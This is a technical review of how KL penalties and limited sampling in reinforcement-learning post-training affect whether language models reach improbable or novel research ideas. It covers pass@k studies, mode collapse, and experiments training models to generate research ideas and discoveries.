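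For Llama-3-8B, one of the models, celebrated and retracted papers were almost equally improbable, so a developer can learn little about a paper's quality from improbability alone. Original research articles had a mean perplexity of 9.15, compared with 12.25 for papers linked to *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 and 12.09 for 327 retracted research articles. Over a 200-token abstract, the celebrated papers would be about 58 nats more improbable than the original research articles, and the retracted ones about 56. At β = 0.05, a policy would need about 2.9 more reward to offset the extra penalty for writing an abstract like those of the celebrated papers, and 2.8 more for one like those of the retracted papers.

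## Is the penalty or limited sampling what keeps models near familiar ideas?

Even without a KL penalty, training can directly reinforce only the replies the policy samples. For extremely improbable ideas, this limit matters more than the weak penalties common in RLVR. With the stronger penalties common in RLHF, either limited sampling or the penalty can block an idea. Experiments that remove the penalty or supply solutions from outside the model help separate the two effects.

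### What training can reinforce

Opus 5 needed a median of 47.5 bits to reach a recent paper's research direction, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 in 10^15. Suppose a run samples 8 replies to each of 4,000 prompts, or 32,000 replies in total. If an idea has that probability on every prompt, the chance that it appears even once is about 1 in 6 billion. The guessing game gives only a lower limit on an idea's probability, but the true value would have to be about 4 billion times higher for the idea to have an even chance of appearing.

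The table compares this barrier with the penalty for a policy that always proposes the idea.

| Probability of the idea | Chance of appearing in 32,000 replies | Penalty, β = 0.05 | Penalty, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost certain | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 310,000 | 1.15 | 0.023 |
| 5 in 10^15 | 1 in 6 billion | 1.65 | 0.033 |

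The penalty for settling on an idea grows with the logarithm of the idea's improbability, while the chance of sampling a very rare idea falls in proportion to its probability. At β = 0.001, a high reward for a 1-in-10-billion idea would easily exceed the penalty of 0.023, but almost no run would sample the idea, even with the penalty removed. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be about 1.15. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that exceeds the maximum reward, so even a run that found the idea by chance would score worse by settling on it.

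In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. Each problem's physical set-up was supplied in one of five ways. The reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. The extra information changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it helped more than ordinary training on new problems.

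Training can also affect replies the model never samples, because all replies depend on the same network parameters. Huang and colleagues approximate the effect of reinforcing one reply on the log-probability of another as the learning rate times the reinforced reply's advantage times the inner product of the two replies' gradients. Where the gradients point in similar directions, both replies become more likely. In their tests on mathematics problems, this link was much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between those that used different methods. Reinforcement therefore probably helps unseen versions of a familiar approach more than it helps an unseen approach.

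Making wrong replies less likely also leaves more probability for other replies. But if training eliminated replies that made up 99% of a policy's probability and scaled up the rest equally, an idea with a probability of 5 in 10^15 would rise only to 5 in 10^13.

### Reaching a distant idea in steps

A policy can still arrive at an idea it would never have sampled at the start. Suppose the 5-in-10^15 idea consists of five choices, each with a probability of about 1 in 725 given the ones before it. The first choice should appear about 44 times in 32,000 replies. If the reward increases with each good choice, training can make the first one common, after which the second starts to appear regularly, and so on. If only the complete idea earns a reward, training has no signal to make the first choice more common.

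Reaching an idea in steps doesn't reduce the total penalty as long as the reference model stays fixed. The total is still 32.9 nats, or about 6.6 for each of five steps. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.33 per step. If the five steps share a maximum reward of 1 equally, each earns only 0.20, which is less than its penalty. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.007 per step. A reward for partial progress can therefore remove the sampling barrier and, at the higher β, leave the penalty as the main obstacle.

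The steps can also come from other tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) finds that RLVR can make a model better at sub-tasks it could already solve, and so build complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught a model to combine what it remembered with information in the prompt in ways its supervised training hadn't shown, but only if the model had already mastered the separate skills. Otherwise, training just amplified what the model did before.

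Missing skills are harder to supply. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on composed tasks carried over to problems with a different structure but helped only modestly when the new tasks needed skills outside the training set, such as computing in several dimensions. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result by Foster and colleagues, that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

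These findings apply better to research ideas that combine known concepts than to ideas that need a concept the model lacks. But the experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and few research projects come with a reward for each correct intermediate step.

### Does RLVR reach beyond its starting model?

Researchers usually measure the range of problems a model can solve by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

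In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three areas, the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

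Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so training seems mostly to have increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce.

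*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises its finding that long training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the objection that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore. ProRL kept the KL penalty but occasionally replaced the reference model with a newer one.

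Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared two ProRL models with their 1.5-billion-parameter base. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. They gave each model at least 1,024 attempts per question and recorded which questions it answered correctly at least once. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base had missed and failed to solve 175 that the base had solved.

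ProRL's advantage over the base model varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown, which supports the claim that it reached new solutions. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

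A model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, based on how standard training allocates its updates. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and the estimated pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy.

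In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the model was instead updated only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Those updates can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, so training against wrong answers may sometimes expand the range of problems a model can solve more than reinforcing correct answers does.

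Ordinary training doesn't always reduce coverage either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret the result as better use of existing knowledge, partly because the model's internal ability to detect reasoning mistakes hardly changed. The problems were also easy enough that the model could solve nearly all of them at the start.

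The largest comparison of released models suggests that RLVR lets models solve few new problems. Yang compared 20 RLVR models with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the token limit, "reliability" is being right more often after finishing, and "reach" is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang subtracted the reverse cases from reach, which removes much of the effect of chance. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Only the trained model had solved 144 of the physics problems, and that result held up for 3.5% of them when Yang resampled the answers or read them.

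These studies leave open the possibility that training extends a model's reach somewhat, but the solutions they test are far less improbable than the ideas in the research examples. After 1,024 failures in a row, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 340, by the usual 95% limit. After 8,192 failures, it could be as high as 1 in 2,700. A problem that becomes "solvable" may therefore have gone from a success rate of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, which is little evidence of whether training can reach an idea with a probability of 5 in 10^15.

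### Runs without the penalty

If the penalty were the main restraint, dropping it should let models solve a wider range of problems. Several well-known training recipes have dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), a large-scale RLVR system, has no KL term in its objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and used it to train Oat-Zero without a penalty. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the term.

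Oat-Zero and a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, both trained without a KL penalty, also fell behind their base models at large k, despite starting nearly 30% ahead on a difficult competition test. In Yue and colleagues' own runs without a penalty, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The penalty could have explained the limited reach of the main mathematics models in their study, which came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) and were trained with one.

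They also added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This could mean that a penalty reduces the range of problems the model can solve, although such a large effect is surprising for so small a coefficient. But the trained model fell behind its base model even without the penalty. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but not enough to catch up with the base model.

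Supplying solutions from outside the policy had a much clearer effect. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same problems, once with DAPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the problems, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four.

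Yue and colleagues found a similar benefit from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A model trained this way scored well above its base model at every k they tested. These comparisons are the best evidence that sampling is the tighter limit in RLVR. Giving the policy solutions it hadn't sampled extended the range of problems it could solve, while dropping the penalty didn't and left the policy dependent on its own samples. The comparison is imperfect because example solutions also carry far more information than a mark of right or wrong.

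More recent recipes have dropped the penalty for other reasons. According to Lambert's lecture, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement during training. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work at a command line, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers set β to zero. Higher reward on agent tasks is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the models found new kinds of solution.

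Removing the penalty doesn't always move a model far from its starting point, either. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with β at zero, in which the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing over about a million episodes. Without a matching run that used the penalty, we can't tell how much further the model moved. Recipes that drop the penalty, such as DAPO, still limit how much one update can change a token's probability. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) gives DAPO's upper limit as 28% above the token's probability under the recent snapshot that generated the replies.

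### Why training stays close anyway

On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own samples, seems to favour solutions close to the original model even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that when many policies solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model.

Lambert summarises the main results of a study on why reinforcement learning makes models forget less of their earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. Divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Training on the policy's own samples fully explained the difference between the two methods, and penalising wrong answers had no detectable effect.

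A simple case shows why this might happen. Suppose the original model is right 10% of the time. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the model's correct replies in their original proportions, at a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Another policy always gives the same correct reply, one the original model had a 1-in-a-million chance of producing, at a divergence of 13.8 nats. Both earn the full reward. A policy that learns from its own correct replies will almost always sample the common ones first, and once it is always right, further changes can't increase its reward. Supervised fine-tuning can move a model directly to the distant policy if the training examples contain the rare reply.

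The KL penalty subtracts reward from a distant idea even if the idea is better than every nearby one. The implicit pull depends on which replies the policy samples, so it mainly affects which of several similarly rewarded solutions the policy learns. If a better distant idea does appear, training without a penalty can reinforce it fully. Weakening the penalty should therefore help an improbable research idea more when it has no equally good neighbours than when it has many, provided that the policy can find it.

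### What changing the penalty does to variety

Most experiments on the KL penalty measure how varied a policy's replies are, so they can't show directly whether the penalty holds back new ideas. Replies are varied if they differ from one another, and novel if they were improbable under the reference model. A policy could be varied without being novel by reproducing the reference model's whole range of proposals, or novel without being varied by always proposing the same very strange idea.

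In the best-known early sweep of the KL coefficient, β, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. At their standard setting of 0.05, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than those of the fine-tuned model that served as its reference. Higher values of β made the summaries of the same post even less varied and generally worse, although a stronger penalty should have restored some of the reference model's variety.

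The optimal policy can't explain this result, because at a high β it would be close to the more varied reference model. Training must have ended at a different policy, but the experiment doesn't show why. Later tests on different tasks found effects in opposite directions.

| Work | Task | Change in the penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | summaries | β raised from 0.01 to 1.0 | less variety, generally worse summaries |
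| Yue and colleagues | mathematics | β raised from 0 to 0.001 | similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | proofs in Lean | β raised from 0 to 0.1 | more hard problems stayed solvable, fewer problems improved |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | problems with several solutions | β raised across a range | more variety, lower pass@8 |

The last row comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues. They built tasks in which a program can tell which of several correct solutions a model has given, so a change of wording does not count as a new solution. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of task, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the programming task,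 the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

### Why the variety disappears

A feedback loop can remove a correct answer even when the reward treats it as well as any other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the loop for a simple policy that has a separate adjustable score for each outcome. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

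d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, but the more common one has the larger p, so its probability increases more. It then makes up a larger share of the samples and receives even more reinforcement.

In the earlier example, a model is wrong 90% of the time, gives a familiar correct answer 9% of the time and gives an unusual correct answer 1% of the time. Solving the equations shows that the ratio of familiar to unusual answers rises from 9 to 73 by the time 90% of replies are correct, and to 238 at 99%. By then, the unusual answer has fallen from 1% of replies to 0.4%, even though it earned the full reward whenever it appeared. A real network shares parameters among its replies, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.

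The paper attributes the collapse to the objective itself, but when correct solutions earn equal rewards and there is no KL penalty, the objective doesn't favour one always-correct policy over another. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to the training process. As a solution becomes rare, its chance of being sampled and its expected contribution to the update both approach zero, so the policy is unlikely to recover it.

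The KL penalty opposes this loop only weakly. In the same example, a policy that gives both correct answers in their original proportions has a divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference model, compared with 2.41 nats for one that always gives the familiar answer. Dropping the unusual answer therefore lowers the penalized reward by 0.011 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0001 at β = 0.001. A policy can lose most of its variety while staying almost as close to the reference model as before, which may be why a penalty often fails to prevent collapse.

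Experiments that interrupt the loop support this account. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse*, a policy trained with GRPO on a grid with four equally good regions settled mostly on one, despite an exploration bonus. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared, the policy covered all four. D'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each correct solution the policy found and kept training on all of them equally. This preserved more variety than replaying solutions in proportion to how often the policy had found them.

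Training can make a model more conventional even when no reward favours familiar work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to model how a trait that the reward doesn't target can spread. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average rises in proportion to the covariance between the trait and success. The paper's estimates closely matched the measured changes in traits in language models trained with GRPO.

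Training a model to imitate its own successes could make its thinking more conventional, with or without a KL penalty. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts use a conventional approach that works 60% of the time, and 10% use an unusual approach that works 20% of the time. About 96% of the successful attempts are conventional, so a policy that learns to imitate them will use the unusual approach less often. That may be the right choice for a typical problem, but the policy will have fewer chances to solve a problem that requires the unusual approach.

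Protecting variety only partly solves this problem. In the sweep by d'Aliberti and colleagues, a strong KL penalty could preserve only the variety that the reference model already had. Their replay method can keep a solution from disappearing once the policy has sampled it, but it can't supply the first example.

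## What happened when models were trained to produce research ideas and discoveries?

Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train models directly on research. In one study, the trained model's ideas beat those of its starting model about four times out of five. In another, the model settled on two simple ideas. A third study's model set new records with a KL penalty. The studies' rewards differed as much as their penalties did, so we can learn little about the penalty's own effect by comparing them.

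### Ideas scored by predicted citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first trained a judge to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers had more citations. The training data were 720,341 pairs of preprints, 83% of them in physics, and the two preprints in each pair came from the same field and period. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β was 0.03. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3%, where an answer counted as correct only if it was right in both presentation orders.

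The team then used this judge to train idea generators. A generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up. For each of 4,000 papers, it wrote eight ideas, and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the fraction of the other seven that it beat. The KL coefficient β was 0.001.

Three large models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on whether the trained or the original generator produced the better idea. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won for 81.5% of 200 test papers from the same months as the training papers, and for 83.0% of 200 later ones. The trained 4-billion-parameter generator won for 76.5% and 76.0%, respectively.

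A penalty this weak should hardly matter at the optimum. Take an idea with a surprisal of 69.9 bits, the median that Fable 5.1 needed for recent papers. At β = 0.001, its reward has to be only 0.05 higher than that of a near-certain reply for the two to be equally likely, and one more win out of seven adds 0.14. GRPO's division by σ weakens the penalty further. If this generator stayed close to familiar ideas, the judge or limited sampling is a more likely cause than the penalty.

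But a high win rate doesn't require unfamiliar ideas. If the evaluators rank ideas consistently, the best of five ideas from the original generator would beat a sixth five times out of six, or 83% of the time. A policy that always gave the best of five would diverge from the original by about 0.81 nats (ln 5 − 4/5). Even at β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.08, well below the 0.33 gain in win rate. A generator could therefore match the reported result by choosing better among its usual ideas, even under a penalty 100 times stronger.

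The evaluators also did the same task as the judge that supplied the reward, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count from a pair, supposing that both appeared at the same time. On real papers, the three evaluators' majority vote was right 84.4% of the time, so they were competent at predicting citations. But citations measure popularity, and nobody carried out the ideas.

Much of the gain didn't depend on citation data. When Tong and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter judge as it was before citation training, the larger generator beat its starting model 73.0% of the time on the first test and 70.5% on the later papers. An even contest would give 50%, so about 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement on the first test came from training on an ordinary language model's judgments.

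Some evaluators explicitly favored ideas for being fashionable. In one published example, the original generator proposed a financial model that requests missing data, while the trained generator proposed one that keeps learning from live markets. All three evaluators preferred the trained generator's idea. GLM-5's explanation cited its "alignment with current research trends", and Gemini 3 Pro's explanation praised its "trending, scalable methodologies".

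In another example, the generators started from *The Invisible Leash?*, which studies whether RLVR can take a model beyond its base model. The original generator proposed making the base model's solutions more varied before reinforcement learning begins. The trained generator proposed a bonus for promising solutions that are improbable under the base model. The evaluators chose the bonus, and GPT-5.2 said, among other reasons, that it fit established work on exploration and would be easy to adopt.

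A few examples can't establish how often this happened, but they show that a win in this test can reflect conformity as well as merit, as can a high score from a reward fitted to human reviewers. The ideas were also hard to judge fairly because both generators wrote them as finished abstracts that reported favourable results from experiments nobody had run.

### Plans graded against rubrics

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used human experts as evaluators. The team extracted research goals from published papers, and a rubric for each goal listing what a good plan should contain. A model wrote a plan for each goal, and a frozen copy of the model graded the plan against the rubric.

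Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and to the plan from Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger commercial model, for 59.6%. For medical goals and goals from recent preprints, where a panel of language models graded the plans, training brought relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

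This is better evidence of quality than predicted citations, but it is little evidence about novelty, because the prompt already contained the goal and the model only had to work out how to pursue it. By the same calculation as before, the best of two or three plans from the original model would beat another of its plans 67% to 75% of the time.

The frozen grader may also limit the policy, independently of β. A plan earns a high reward only if the original model grades it as meeting the rubric. The rubric helps by supplying outside knowledge, but it comes from a paper that took one route to the goal. A better plan that took a very different route could miss several rubric items, and removing a KL penalty wouldn't restore those points.

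### Ideas tested by running them

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) based the reward on experimental results. One language model proposed an idea, another wrote the code, and a GPU cluster ran it. The first task was to improve a GRPO recipe that trains a small model on mathematics, with the resulting accuracy as the reward. The second was to improve the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter language model, with training limited to 25 minutes. Its reward was 1 divided by the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error. An idea whose code failed earned zero.

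The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, sampling 256 per round for the first task and 128 for the second. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds on the first task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds on the second. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either task.

On the pretraining task, the model converged on two ideas. One replaced the network's normalisation method with an older one, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training. The two ideas together made up 51 of the 128 samples at the start and 119 at the end.

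The reward's scale helps explain why. The unmodified pretraining recipe had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best recipe that any model found in the paper's other experiments had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. Avoiding a failure therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as going from the baseline to the best known recipe. If every working idea had only matched the baseline, a rise in the success rate from 63% to 80% would account for the whole increase in average reward.

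Suppose a simple idea matches the baseline and its code runs 95% of the time, while an ambitious one scores 0.318 when its code runs, but that happens only half the time. The simple idea's average reward is 0.292 and the ambitious one's is 0.159. The ambitious idea's code would have to run about 92% of the time to match the simple one, so a policy that maximises average reward should drop it. Consistent with this, ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning grew much shorter during training.

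Whether this run used a KL penalty is unclear. Si and colleagues describe the algorithm as standard GRPO, which originally included a penalty, but their description of the training set-up doesn't give a coefficient. They trained on Tinker, a commercial service whose current documentation includes Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, which gives the default coefficient as zero. This suggests that the run had no penalty, but the documentation is newer than the experiment and users can change the default.

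The KL penalty is not a plausible direct cause of the model's narrowing to simple ideas. The original model proposed the two ideas only 40% of the time, and a penalty would have pulled the policy back toward that share. If the run used a penalty, it failed to prevent the narrowing. Otherwise, the run is a clear case of a model narrowing without one.

The size of the shift also gives a rough idea of how strong a KL penalty could have been. Raising the two ideas' share from 51 to 119 out of 128 requires a divergence of at least 0.64 nats. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 would therefore subtract at least 0.064 from the raw reward, more than the 0.052 gain in average reward. A coefficient of 0.05 would subtract at least 0.032. Dividing the reward by σ, as the original GRPO does, would make either penalty weaker relative to the reward.

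We can't tell from this run whether a penalty would have helped to find a better idea. A moderate penalty might have preserved more kinds of ideas. But the best recipe beat the baseline by only 0.011, and a penalty can easily outweigh a gap that small. At β = 0.05, that lead offsets a difference of only 0.22 nats, so the better recipe would become more probable than the baseline only if the original model rated it at least 80% as probable. At β = 0.001, the same lead offsets 11 nats, a factor of about 70,000 in probability.

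Limited sampling was also a barrier. The first task involved about 10,000 ideas in all, so an idea with a one-in-a-million probability had about a 1% chance of appearing even once.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the first task. They put ideas from the previous round into the prompt, added a reward for longer output, and penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. The length reward stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. With the similarity penalty, ideas stayed about as different from one another as before, but the results weren't clearly better than in the main run. The team stopped all three attempts early, so the results are weak evidence against these methods.

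Searching without training worked better. Si and colleagues showed Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 the results of earlier ideas and asked for improved variants and entirely new ones. Over ten rounds, the best accuracy on the first task reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. On the second task, the best recipe cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

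These models were stronger than the one the team trained, so the comparison isn't a fair test of search against reinforcement learning. It does show that a model can improve on its first ideas without moving away from its reference model. The weights never changed, so the KL divergence was zero for any given prompt. Only the prompts changed, to include information about what had worked.

Not all of the improvement came from new concepts. Sonnet's winning recipe removed parts of the standard GRPO objective and then tuned the numerical settings. Some other proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. Si and colleagues treated the ideas' novelty as outside the scope of their study.

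### Training for one exceptional solution

A discovery often requires only one success, however poor the other attempts are. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a training method based on this fact. It trains gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. Most attempts start from one of the better solutions found so far, but the method also sometimes selects solutions that the model has rarely built on.

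The method replaces the average reward with the objective

J = log E[ exp(k R) ]

where R is the reward of an attempt. The paper calls the exponent's coefficient β, but it is k here because it isn't the penalty coefficient. When k is close to zero, maximising J is nearly the same as maximising the average reward. As k grows, the best attempts dominate. For the two ideas in the pretraining example, the ambitious one becomes preferable once k exceeds about 58, even though its code fails half the time.

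Each attempt receives a weight, w = exp(kR) / E[exp(kR)], and training uses the advantage

A = w − 1 − λ log( π / π_ref )

The last term is the KL penalty toward the original model. Its coefficient, λ, was 0.1 for nearly all the problems and 0.01 for two programming contests.

The method adjusts k for each group of 64 attempts. It raises k until the weights differ from equal weights by a KL divergence of ln 2, which is the divergence if the better half of the attempts shared all the weight equally. If one attempt scores higher than 63 equal ones, it gets about 31% of the total weight, or 20 times an equal share, whether it leads by 0.1 or by 0.0001. A small improvement on a record therefore gives as strong a signal as a large one, whereas under average reward it would give almost none.

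This also makes λ = 0.1 a weaker penalty than the same number in ordinary training. Holding k fixed and solving for the optimal policy gives the earlier rule for reward leads, but with weights in place of rewards:

w(a) − w(b) = λ log( π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) )

A solution that is a million times less probable than the alternative under the original model needs a weight 1.38 higher to offset the KL penalty. If one attempt in 64 is the best, it has a weight of 20, and each of the others has a weight of 0.7. That weight must fall as the solution becomes more common, and it can't exceed 2 once the solution makes up half of the attempts. Even then, the difference in weights could offset up to 20 nats, enough for a solution 485 million times less probable than the alternative under the original model.

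The results included several new records.

| Problem | Better direction | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.1 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound | lower | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | 0.1 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | 0.1 |
| GPU program for a protein-folding operation, H100 | lower | 1,371 µs | 1,161 µs | 0.1 |
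| Same program, A100 | lower | 4,532 µs | 2,198 µs | 0.1 |
| Programming contest, fishing nets | higher | 566,997 | 567,062 | 0.01 |
| Programming contest, production planning | higher | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 | 0.01 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | higher | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.1 |

The method also matched the best known solutions to two circle-packing problems, but it failed to beat the best human entry in a second GPU contest. These results show that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 doesn't always prevent discovery. They don't show that the penalty was harmless, because a run without it might have done better or found the same solutions sooner.

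### What made the difference

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the H100 problem, keeping the number of attempts the same in every version.

| Training objective | Starting point for attempts | Best running time |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best result, k adjusted | earlier solutions, full selection rule | 1,203 µs |
| Favours the best result, k adjusted | earlier solutions, simpler selection rule | 1,329 µs |
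| Favours the best result, k fixed at 2 | earlier solutions, full selection rule | 1,484 µs |
| Average reward | earlier solutions, full selection rule | 1,986 µs |
| No training | earlier solutions, full selection rule | 2,061 µs |
| Favours the best result, k adjusted | initial program only | 5,274 µs |
| Average reward | initial program only | 5,329 µs |
| No training, best of 25,600 | initial program only | 5,352 µs |

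Letting the model build on earlier solutions mattered most. Even without training, it cut the best program's running time from about 5,300 to 2,061 µs. Training without it barely helped. When the two were combined, training on average reward reduced the time only to 1,986 µs, while the objective that favours the best result reduced it to 1,203 µs. These appear to be single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to luck, but the initial drop from about 5,300 µs is hard to explain that way.

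None of these versions changes λ. The two contests that used λ = 0.01 involved different problems from those that used 0.1, so comparing their results can't isolate the penalty's effect either.

Building on earlier solutions can also lower the penalty, because the earlier solution is in the prompt for both the policy and the original model. Suppose a good program requires five changes, each with a surprisal of 6.6 nats under the original model. A policy that always made all five in one reply would have a divergence of 33 nats. If each reply starts from the last solution and adds one change, the divergence on each prompt is only 6.6 nats. The model can then reach a program it would almost never write directly from the initial one, without a large penalty on any single reply.

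The H100 results fit this explanation. The untrained model never got below 5,352 µs in 25,600 attempts from the initial program. Its chance of writing a 1,203 µs program in one attempt was therefore below about 1 in 8,500 (95% upper limit), and probably far smaller.

How novel the solutions were is a separate question. The GPU contest's organisers reviewed the winning program and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. The program combined many small operations to reduce memory traffic and left the large matrix multiplications to an existing library. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model relied on linear programming, as earlier work had, and then learned to focus on the most important constraints.

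The Erdős result looks less conventional. The previous best construction was symmetric and had 95 pieces, while the new one was asymmetric and had 600. But the untrained model also beat the old record, with a bound of 0.380906 from 25,600 attempts. So a result can be new to mathematics without being especially improbable under the model, and someone can find it by sampling enough attempts and checking each one.

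### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so their training didn't prevent major discoveries. Without published training settings, these results don't show whether the models had a KL penalty, how strong it was, or how improbable the key steps were under the reference model. They also don't show how much of the success came from training and how much, if any, came from making many attempts at a problem. And success on proofs that a checker can verify is weak evidence about proposals that a learned judge has to score.

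### The missing experiment

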